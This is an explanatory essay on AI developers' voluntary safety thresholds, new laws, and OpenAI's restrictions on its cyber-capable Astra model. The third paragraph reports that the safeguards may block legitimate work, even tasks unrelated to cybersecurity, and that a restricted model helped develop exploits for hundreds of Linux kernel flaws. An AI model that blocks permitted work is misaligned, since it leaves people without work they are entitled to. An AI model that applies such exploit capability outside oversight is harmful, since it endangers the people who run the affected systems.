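The weakness of voluntary thresholds is that the company that sets them can also change them. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the framework was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 as Astra neared that level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The safeguards OpenAI has announced since July are stricter than before, but a competitor under commercial pressure could loosen its own.

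Some laws now back these promises. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law specifies which ability should stop a release. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. Its support makes such a law more likely to pass, though a company of its size can also afford compliance costs that a smaller rival can't.

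Stricter duties have drawbacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This hurts defenders most, because they need the same abilities as attackers. Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that another restricted model helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many robots and drones use. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers and proposed patches, but a small drone company outside the access programme can't use the model to check its own code.

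Stricter duties are easier to justify for makers of drones and robots. Separate keys and checks on who owns which machine cost little to include during design, and they protect customers from both human and AI attackers. Continuous reassessment would cost much more, and the strongest test supporting it so far comes from a company that sells the service. Regulators could begin by enforcing these basic requirements. They could also ask AI developers to test their most capable models on copies of drone-fleet services and industrial controllers before release.
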